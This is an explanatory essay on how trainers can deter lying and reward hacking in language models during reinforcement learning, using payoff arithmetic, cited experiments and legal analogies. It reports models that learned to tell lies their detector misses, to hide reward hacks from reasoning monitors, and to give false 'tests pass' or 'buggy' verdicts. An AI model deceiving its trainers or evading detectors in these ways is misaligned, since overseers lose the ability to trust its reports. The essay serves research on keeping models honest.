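The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer, and trained a lie detector on 5% of it. They then simulated raters who chose between the two answers in most of the remaining examples. The difference in payoff between the answers determined how often a rater chose each one. Raters chose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie 12% of the time by the paper's formula, though its text gives 5%. At rates of 73% and 12%, raters choose the truth more than half the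 time once the detector catches about 38% of lies, so the randomness in their choices raises the threshold only slightly.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two training methods. With GRPO, the model wrote its own answers, and a reward model trained on the raters' choices scored them. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the original pairs of answers, without a reward model. A separate language model, which agreed with human judgments 91% of the time, then labeled which of the trained model's answers were lies. The next table shows three of the trained models.

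| Method | Lies caught in the dataset | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With 57% detection, a lie should earn 0.29 on average, well below the 1 for honesty, yet the model lied almost all the time. Across the experiments, GRPO models became mostly deceptive when the detector caught less than roughly 70% to 75% of lies, about twice the rate in the formula. In an appendix, this threshold is nearer 60% for the usual reward model and about 75% for one trained on the exact payoffs. DPO models became more deceptive gradually as detection got worse, but at realistic detection rates they lied less than 25% of the time. Before any of this training, Llama lied in about 22% of its answers.

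### The detection rate changes as the model learns

The 57% detection rate applies to the lies in the dataset. Training depends on the share of the model's current lies that the detector catches, and each update can change that share by discouraging the caught lies and encouraging the missed ones. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, some models learned to avoid detection.

Suppose a model's first 100 answers are 50 honest ones, 35 lies that the detector catches and 15 that it misses. The detection rate q is then 70%, and a lie earns −0.1 on average. If training reduces the caught lies to 5 in a later 100 answers and leaves the missed ones at 15, q falls to 25%. A lie now earns 1.25 on average, more than the truth, although the detector and the penalty haven't changed. A larger F would help for a while, but if the only lies left are ones the detector never catches, no penalty can discourage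 them.

In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, the change during training favoured honesty, because the checker rewarded better evidence and the model learned to provide it. With a lie detector, the same kind of learning can work against honesty, but only if there is some pattern in the lies the detector misses.

DPO gives a model much less chance to learn such a pattern, because it never scores the model's own answers. Limiting how far a GRPO model could move from its starting point also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies under weak limits, but stronger limits reduced deception towards zero. The strength of the limit mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

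How good detection had to be to keep the trained model honest also depended on the reward model. When the detector missed very few lies, the reward model had too few examples to learn which lies would go undetected, so the trained model could not easily learn this either. The reward model that learned the payoffs more efficiently therefore needed better detection. This makes the threshold for a larger system hard to predict. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer missed lies, but they also found that detectors become more accurate as models grow. Their training runs on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

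False alarms can weaken the penalty during training too. In the main experiments, a careful rater reviewed every answer that the detector flagged, so honest answers kept their reward. In another version, flagged answers lost their reward without review. The results were similar until the detector caught more than 90% of lies. Above that rate, it also flagged many honest answers, and deception began to rise again. This result is preliminary and seems to depend heavily on one run.

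### How to run the test

A trainer can test whether a penalty holds by training several copies of a model and varying F and q separately. Li and colleagues did something similar for reward hacking, concentrating their checks on groups in which few answers had passed the weaker test. When they checked 10% of the answers that had passed and gave a caught hack a reward of −2.5, hacking continued in 40% to 45% of answers. Lowering that reward to −11.5 reduced hacking to 2% within 20 steps, but it rose to 10% by step 40 and to 45% soon after they resumed training. When they kept the reward at −2.5 and raised the checking rate to 20%, hacking stayed below 0.3% in the last ten of the 40 steps. A run of only 20 steps would have hidden the advantage of more checking over a heavier penalty.

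For a lie detector, four combinations are enough to start with. The table uses Cundy and Gleave's rewards for truth and undetected lies, and shows the average reward for a lie when the reward for honesty is 1.

| Detection rate | F = 1 | F = 4 | F = 4, clipped at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.2 | −1.6 | 0.2 |

If the detector catches 60% of lies, the trainer can get a rate of 20% by randomly ignoring two-thirds of its flags. This reduces detection equally for every kind of lie and doesn't require a second, weaker detector. Without a clip, lying has a higher expected reward than honesty at first only when detection is 20% and F is 1. Each combination needs several runs with different random seeds, and the runs should continue well past any early swing in behaviour.

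The trainer should also measure how many honest answers the penalty suppresses. Before training, the model can attempt each test question eight times. If it later declines to answer questions it got right every time, it has almost certainly become too cautious. The test should also include questions where the answer that usually signals a lie is true, such as working programs for a model that might bluff by answering "correct". The trainer should report the results for these questions separately, since a large loss of honest answers on them might barely change the overall average.

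To count the remaining lies, the trainer needs a detector or human raters that played no part in training. Cundy and Gleave recommend such held-out monitoring. If the training detector flags fewer lies but the independent count has not dropped, q has fallen. The trainer can estimate the current q as the share of independently found lies that the training detector flags, ideally every few dozen steps. The trainer should not use the independent detector to choose which version of the model to keep, because repeated selection would gradually make it part of the training.

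Developers can do some of this testing before training. Li and colleagues took the starting model's answers to about 1,000 prompts and calculated whether the planned checks and penalty would push hacking up or down overall. That direction correctly predicted whether hacking would stop in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded the prediction in advance. The calculation can help reject a bad design without a training run, but it uses the detection rate at the start, so it can miss later changes in that rate. It also did not show which of two promising designs would work better.

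A further test, proposed here and not yet established, is to raise F and see whether behaviour changes. If it doesn't, a cap is probably limiting the penalty. The cap could be a clip, the bottom of a grading scale or division by the group's spread. For example, F = 1 could be compared with F = 4 at a detection rate of 20%. Without a cap, the larger F should make honesty the better choice at the start, so a cap is likely if the models lie just as much with either penalty. A run by Li and colleagues that standardized rewards fits this idea, because hacking stopped whether the reward for a caught hack was −2.5 or −0.25.

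The diagnostic works only while the model still lies and the checker still catches some of the lies. Raising q, the probability of detection, provides a control. If raising q reduces lying but raising F does not, a cap is the likely reason. If neither reduces lying, the trainer should look at the sampled answers, because the groups may contain no caught lies, or no honest answers to reinforce.

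## Restoring deterrence in training without a larger penalty

If raising F changes nothing but raising q still reduces lying, the trainer has probably reached a cap. The most direct remedy is to remove the cap by rescaling the rewards, applying the penalty after the clip, or turning off the division by the group's spread. If the cap is keeping training stable, or a larger penalty might make the model stop answering, the trainer can leave the penalty alone and change something else.

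The examples below use the coding model that has failed to make a program pass its tests. It earns 1 for an undetected false report that the tests pass and 0.2 for admitting failure. A caught false report earns −1, the lowest reward the software allows. Honesty has the higher expected reward only if the checker catches more than 40% of false reports, and in these examples it catches 25%. Training uses mean-centring.

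### Catching more lies

Better detection is usually the first thing to try, because it helps under any cap that still leaves a caught lie with less than an honest answer. One way to get it is to add a second check. Suppose people examine a random share, a, of the reports that the checker passes, and always recognize a false one. The total detection rate is then

q = 0.25 + 0.75 × a

so they must examine more than 20% of those reports to bring q above 40%. The model cannot learn to avoid random checks, because they do not depend on what a report says. It can learn to avoid the original checker, though, and if that checker ended up catching nothing, people would have to examine more than 40% of reports.

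A trainer can also set a lie detector to flag more answers. In one of Cundy and Gleave's settings, the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest answers and caught about 68% of lies. In another, it wrongly flagged 1% and caught about 91%. Their GRPO models mostly became deceptive when detection fell below 70% to 75%, so the first setting is below that range and the second is above it. In a batch of 5,000 honest answers and 5,000 lies, switching to the second setting would send about 45 more honest answers and 1,150 more lies to a careful rater. The number of reviews would rise from about 3,400 to 4,600, which seems a modest amount of extra work.

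The trainer can also lower the detector's threshold during a run. One model, trained with a detector that caught 57% of the lies in the dataset, learned to tell lies that scored just low enough to avoid being flagged. Many of these lies still scored far higher than truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though it would also have raised more false alarms.

Moya and colleagues proved that if a checker passes every correct answer and some wrong ones, no method that uses only the training record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones, however many verdicts it collects from that checker. If two answers pass but only one is correct, the verdicts are the same whichever one it is, and so is the rest of the record, including the model's probabilities and gradients. An update that makes the wrong answer rarer in one case would therefore make the correct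 answer rarer in the other. A method based on a good guess about which answers are wrong might still work, but a guarantee requires some true labels, which can come from audits or from the labeled examples used to train a lie detector.

Letting rewards depend on a model's written reasoning can backfire. In a small training run that did this, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

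Raising detection is like adding police, but the effect is less gradual. In the town with 1,000 potential offenders, people's gains varied, so each extra percentage point of detection deterred a few more people. The coding model has a single set of payoffs and therefore a single threshold, so raising detection from 25% to 35% may achieve very little, while raising it from 35% to 45% may end most of the lying. Real training covers many kinds of prompt with different gains and detection rates, which makes the change less abrupt.

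### Paying less for unchecked claims

The trainer can also reduce u, the reward for an undetected lie. Lowering u from 1 to 0.5 reduces the required detection rate from 40% to 20%, so the checker's 25% detection rate is enough.

However, the software cannot distinguish an undetected lie from the truth. A model that really has fixed the program makes the same report and gets the same reward. Cutting that reward to 0.5 reduces the advantage of fixing the program over admitting failure from 0.8 to 0.3.

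A stricter check can recover some of the difference. Suppose the trainer can confirm half of the genuine successes, and gives a reward of 1 for a confirmed success and 0.5 for a report it has neither confirmed nor refuted. A genuine success then receives 0.75 on average, while an undetected lie still receives 0.5. If the trainer could confirm every genuine success, unconfirmed reports could get no reward.

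Bottman and Oblomkov did this in the extra training that some of their logic models received first, and those models gave the honest verdict on 90% to 99.5% of the relevant problems throughout. The same scheme would fail on their code task, because a model that was never rewarded for answering "correct" would have no incentive to give that answer even when it was true.

The law has less control over what an undetected offender gains. A shop can make robbery less worthwhile by keeping little cash in the till, but a legislature cannot decide how much a thief earns from a stolen car.

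### Paying more for verified honesty

Raising h, the reward for honesty, also narrows the gap. The next table changes one reward at a time by 0.4.

| Change | Undetected lie | Honest report | Caught lie | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2 | −1 | 40% |
| Larger penalty, if the cap allowed it | 1 | 0.2 | −1.4 | 33% |
| Lower reward for an undetected lie | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 | 25% |
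| Higher reward for honesty | 1 | 0.6 | −1 | 20% |

Raising the reward for honesty restores the most deterrence. Cutting the reward for an undetected lie narrows the gap between the two rewards by the same amount, but it also reduces how much the model loses when it is caught lying.

The trainer should give the extra 0.4 only for honesty that a check confirms. Otherwise the model could get it by reporting failure on a program that works. The trainer can confirm an admission of failure by running the tests, but other kinds of honesty are harder to confirm. If the trainer could confirm only half of the honest reports, the average reward for an honest report would be 0.4, and the required detection rate would be 30%.

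Raising h has the same side effect as lowering u, because it narrows the gap between the rewards for an honest failure and a success. When h is 0.6, fixing the program earns only 0.4 more than admitting failure. If an admission earned more than a working program, the model would do best to break its own code and report the failure.

Whether to raise the reward for honesty or lower the reward for a bluff depends partly on what else the bluff's verdict is used for. On the code task, "correct" earns b on every program. Halving b therefore weakens the pull from working programs as well as the appeal of bluffing, and helps about as much as doubling r, the reward for an honest answer with valid evidence. On the logic task, a "yes" with a valid proof always earns 1, so lowering b doesn't change the pull from true statements. By Bottman and Oblomkov's formula, the difference between p × r and b is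 then what matters early in training. With p × r at 0.57 and b at 0.6, halving b adds 0.3 to that difference and doubling r adds 0.57.

A model rewarded too heavily for one verdict can give that verdict even when it is wrong, as the code models did when they called about half of the working programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov cite two other cases. Cheng, Dai and Sun trained a model to stop agreeing with false mathematical statements, and the share of true statements it called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%. Zhan and colleagues found that a model trained to debug programs, with unit tests as the only source of reward, learned to report bugs in code that had none.

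The closest legal counterpart is leniency for self-reporting. Many regulators reduce the fine for a company that reports its own violation, which gives companies a reason to be honest without raising the maximum fine.

### Starting generously and then cutting the reward

A high reward for honesty need not be permanent. Bottman and Oblomkov propose a schedule for tasks in which a bluff always pays:

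1. Train with a reward r high enough that p × r / b is above 1, so that honest answers survive and the model gets better at producing evidence.
2. Measure p again. Cut r to the lower value once p × r / b is above 1 at that value too.

On the two-level logic task, p began at 0.77, so r had to exceed 1.30 times b. After 100 generous steps, p was 0.866, and r had to exceed only 1.15 times b. The researchers then cut r from about 3.9 times b to 1.23 times b, which had been too low for the original model.

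In the three-level task, the generous stage rewarded only valid evidence and raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. The next stage set r at 1.39 times b. The table compares these models with ones trained at the lower reward from the start.

| Task | Training | Runs | Lowest honesty at the lower reward | Honesty at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Generous, then cut | 1 | 89% | 99% |
| Two levels | Lower reward from the start | 4 | 6% to 48% | 68% to 85% |
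| Three levels | Generous, then cut | 3 | at least 67% | 78% to 82% |
| Three levels | Lower reward from the start | 3 | 4% to 15% | 20% to 47% |

Bluffs returned after the cut in the two-level run. They made up about 8% of the model's answers to the false statements between steps 21 and 60, then fell below 2% by the last 20 steps. Most groups that contained both a bluff and an honest answer favoured honesty, because about 90% of the honest answers had valid evidence, above the 81% needed to break even.

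Bottman and Oblomkov also tested whether a generous reward alone was enough. They reran the generous stage on the two-level task with the lottery, which rewards honest verdicts at random instead of checking their evidence. The model stayed honest during that stage, but p did not improve. After the cut to the checked reward, honesty dropped to 29% before recovering to 83%. Better evidence therefore seems to have prevented such a dip in the earlier run. The recovery also suggests that the rule for when to cut is cautious, since p × r / b was only 0.93 at the switch.

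These results are promising but come from very few models. Each task had only one model trained with the high reward, so all three runs on the harder task started from the same model. The researchers did not try the schedule on code, where a permanently high reward did the most damage and a temporary one would be most useful. But even a temporary high reward might teach the model to call working programs buggy before the reward is cut.

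The schedule works only if honest answers improve with practice. If the trainer has a lie detector and a capped penalty, a generous stage may make the model honest for a while, but practice does not raise q. Once the trainer restores the original payoffs, lying again earns more expected reward than honesty. The legal equivalent of the schedule is a temporary subsidy for safety equipment, which can end once firms have learned to use it cheaply.

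### Raising the penalty until the model complies

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the trainer choose how much lying to tolerate and leaves the software to find the penalty. The software keeps a number, μ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and gives a caught lie a reward of −μ. After each batch of answers it adjusts the multiplier:

new μ = old μ + step size × (share of answers caught lying − share allowed)

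and never lets it fall below zero. The penalty rises while the model breaks the limit and falls when the model is comfortably within it.

Suppose the coding model lies in half of its reports and the checker catches a quarter of those lies, so 12.5% of reports are caught lies. The trainer allows 2.5% and sets the step size to 1. The multiplier μ starts at zero and rises by 0.1 per batch. At this detection rate, honesty has the higher expected reward once μ is above 2.2, which takes about 22 batches if the amount of lying stays the same. But μ keeps rising until the share of caught lies has fallen to 2.5%, so it will overshoot 2.2. Even if the model stops lying, μ falls by only 0.025 per batch, a quarter of the speed at which it rose. An excessive penalty can therefore last long enough to suppress honest answers.

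This method removes the guesswork about F, but it doesn't remove a cap. If the software adds the penalty to the reward and then clips the total at −1, raising μ has no further effect once the total reaches −1. Engineers often cap μ too, because it would otherwise rise indefinitely when the model cannot meet the limit. With μ capped at 1, keeping the coding model honest again requires 40% detection, and the model can go on breaking the limit for as long as training lasts.

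Some implementations divide the whole update by 1 + μ instead. This keeps the update from growing and preserves the balance between the penalty and the other rewards. But a large μ weakens the task reward, which at μ = 19 has only a twentieth of its original influence. If the software standardizes the honesty reward separately, as GDPO does, the multiplier has to apply to that reward's weight, because standardization cancels any change in the reward's size.

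More seriously, the limit applies only to lies that the checker catches. If the checker catches 25% of lies, limiting caught lies to 2.5% of reports allows 10% of reports to be lies. If the model learns to evade the checker, the measured share of lies falls to zero and μ falls with it, even if every report is false. To avoid this, the trainer can set μ from a small random sample that people have checked, and use the automatic checker only to decide which answers get the penalty. Then μ will keep rising if the model evades the checker. Raising μ still cannot deter lies that the checker never catches, but the trainer will be able to see the problem from its continued rise.

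Constrained methods can miss their targets even when detection is perfect. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared their Minmax penalty with two constrained methods, one of which used a Lagrange multiplier, on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting hazards. They set the permitted level of harm to zero, which worked better than the other limits they tried, but robots trained with the constrained methods still often hit hazards. With a limit of zero, a Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall. These experiments date from 2023 and involve simulated robots, so they are only weak evidence about language models.

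Tradable pollution permits work similarly. The government limits total pollution, and the price of a permit rises until companies pollute no more than that limit. Some systems have a maximum price, at which the government sells as many extra permits as companies want. Pollution can then exceed the original limit, just as lying can exceed its limit when the multiplier reaches its cap.

### Keeping the model close to an honest one

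Instead of changing the payoffs for lying, a trainer can limit how far the model moves from a reference model that is already fairly honest. The usual method subtracts a charge from the reward:

score = reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the charge. If training could maximize this score exactly, the odds of a lie against an honest answer would be

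odds in the reference model × e^((reward for the lie − reward for honesty) / β)

A lie that the detector never catches earns 2 under Cundy and Gleave's rewards, while the truth earns 1. Suppose the reference model tells such a lie once in 1,000 answers and is otherwise truthful.

| β | Increase in the odds of the lie | Share of answers that are lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,026 times | 96% |
| 0.25 | 55 times | 5% |
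| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 0.7% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.3% |

The penalty, F, does not appear in this calculation, because the detector never catches the lie. This remedy is the only one here that restrains such lies without improving detection or changing their reward. Real training stops before it reaches the exact maximum, so the table is unsuitable for choosing β.

In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, when the detector caught about 70% of lies, the model was honest with a strong limit and deceptive without one. Its answers also became repetitive when β was very low: at 0.001, every answer opened with the same note about responding with caution, followed by "initial reports" and a vague approximation. A sudden loss of variety like this is a useful warning that a model has found a way around its detector.

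The reference model was not especially honest. It had learned from the answers that the simulated raters chose, and at that detection rate nearly a third of those answers would have been lies. A strong limit still brought lying close to zero, probably by keeping the model's lies similar to the ones in the dataset, most of which the detector could catch. On this account, the limit keeps q from falling, so the penalty can still deter lying.

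The limit also slows useful learning. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 more than the usual answer, and the reference model finds it once in 1,000 attempts. With β at 0.5, the trained model would produce it only 0.7% of the time, as often as the lie in the table. Moya and colleagues point out more generally that such a limit uses no new information about which answers are correct, so it cannot guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that strong limits are practical for the largest models, whose developers have been using smaller and smaller values of β.

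Similarly, a safety regulator that requires firms to follow approved procedures does not need to collect money from them after an accident, but it holds back firms that have found a better procedure.

### Bonuses and workers who cannot pay

Employers face their own version of the problem, because a worker who owns little has little to lose by cheating. In a 1974 article on paying law enforcers, Gary Becker and George Stigler considered officials who might take bribes. Suppose a bribe is worth 500 and the employer catches 20% of bribe-takers, who lose both the bribe and the job. The official stays honest if

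0.8 × 500 < 0.2 × (how much the job is worth above the official's next best option)

so the job must be worth more than 2,000 extra. Becker and Stigler suggested that officials could put up a bond when they start, and get it back when they retire if nobody has caught them cheating. An official who can put up 2,000 needs no extra pay. One who can put up only 1,500 needs a surplus of 500, and one with nothing needs the full 2,000.

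David Sappington's 1983 article on limited liability contracts applies the same idea to honest reporting. A worker signs a contract and only then learns how favourable the conditions are, which the employer cannot observe. If the worker could bear any loss, the employer could sell them the whole project for a fixed price, and they would make efficient choices because every gain and loss would be their own. A worker with limited assets cannot pay that price when conditions turn out badly. The employer has to leave some surplus to workers in good conditions, who would otherwise claim that conditions were bad. To limit this surplus, the employer asks for less than the efficient amount of work in bad conditions.

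Robert Innes's 1990 article considers a project in which the investor cannot observe the entrepreneur's effort. The entrepreneur cannot pay the investor more than the project earns. If the payment to the investor must never fall as profits rise, the best contract is a loan, because the entrepreneur then keeps everything above a fixed repayment. Even so, the entrepreneur works less than would be efficient.

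In all three cases, someone has to bear a cost because the worker or entrepreneur cannot pay enough. In training, the surplus is extra reward, which the trainer can add without spending money and the model has no use for. Suppose the trainer wants a penalty of 3 for the coding model, so that the rewards are 1 for an undetected lie, 0.2 for honesty and −3 for a caught lie. The trainer could instead keep the penalty at 1 and add a bonus of 2 to every answer that the checker does not catch lying, including the lies it misses. The rewards are then 3, 2.2 and −1, each 2 higher than before. Mean-centring therefore produces the same advantages, and both schemes need the checker to catch 20% of lies.

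Clipping breaks this equivalence. If the software keeps rewards between −1 and 1, the version with the penalty pays 1 for a working program, 0.2 for admitting failure and −1 for a detected lie, so deterring lies requires detecting 40% of them. The version with the bonus pays 1, 1 and −1. An undetected lie then earns no more than admitting failure, so any chance of detection is enough. But clipping also reduces the reward for a working program from 3 to 1, the same as for admitting failure, so the model has no reason to fix the program. In training, a bonus therefore weakens the incentive to do the task well, but only when it narrows the gap between the rewards for success and honest failure.

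### Where training differs from law

A court can do little to change an offender's wealth or the gain from an offense, but a developer chooses the equivalents of both in training. The developer can widen the range of rewards, or reduce the gain from lying until a small penalty is enough to deter it. When a penalty is too weak, the developer therefore has to ask why the penalty is limited and how removing the limit would affect the rest of training.

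A model in training also has no assets to hide. New York's taxi owners could reduce what they could lose by borrowing against their medallions, but a model cannot reduce the range of rewards, which is set in the software, unless it is an agent with access to its own grading code. A model can learn to hide its lies, however, so the legal literature on detection and on fining the innocent is directly useful to a trainer, while rules about debt, bonds and parent companies are of little use.

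Becker's very large and very rare fine works in law because people hear about it. A model learns from a penalty only when one of its sampled answers receives it, and a training run may be too short for that to happen. Suppose the coding model makes a particular kind of false report once in 10,000 answers, and the checker catches a tenth of these reports. With a penalty of 15, honesty earns more reward on average, because a detection rate of only 5% is needed. A run of 200 updates with 512 answers each would contain about ten of these false reports, and the checker would catch about one. There is a 36% chance that it would catch none, in which case every update involving this kind of false report would encourage it.

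A larger penalty would not help in those runs. The trainer could use prompts that more often elicit lies, so the checker has more of them to catch. Another option is Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of answers that already exist. The trainer can write a lie into a pair as the rejected answer, so training can discourage it even if the model would almost never have produced it.
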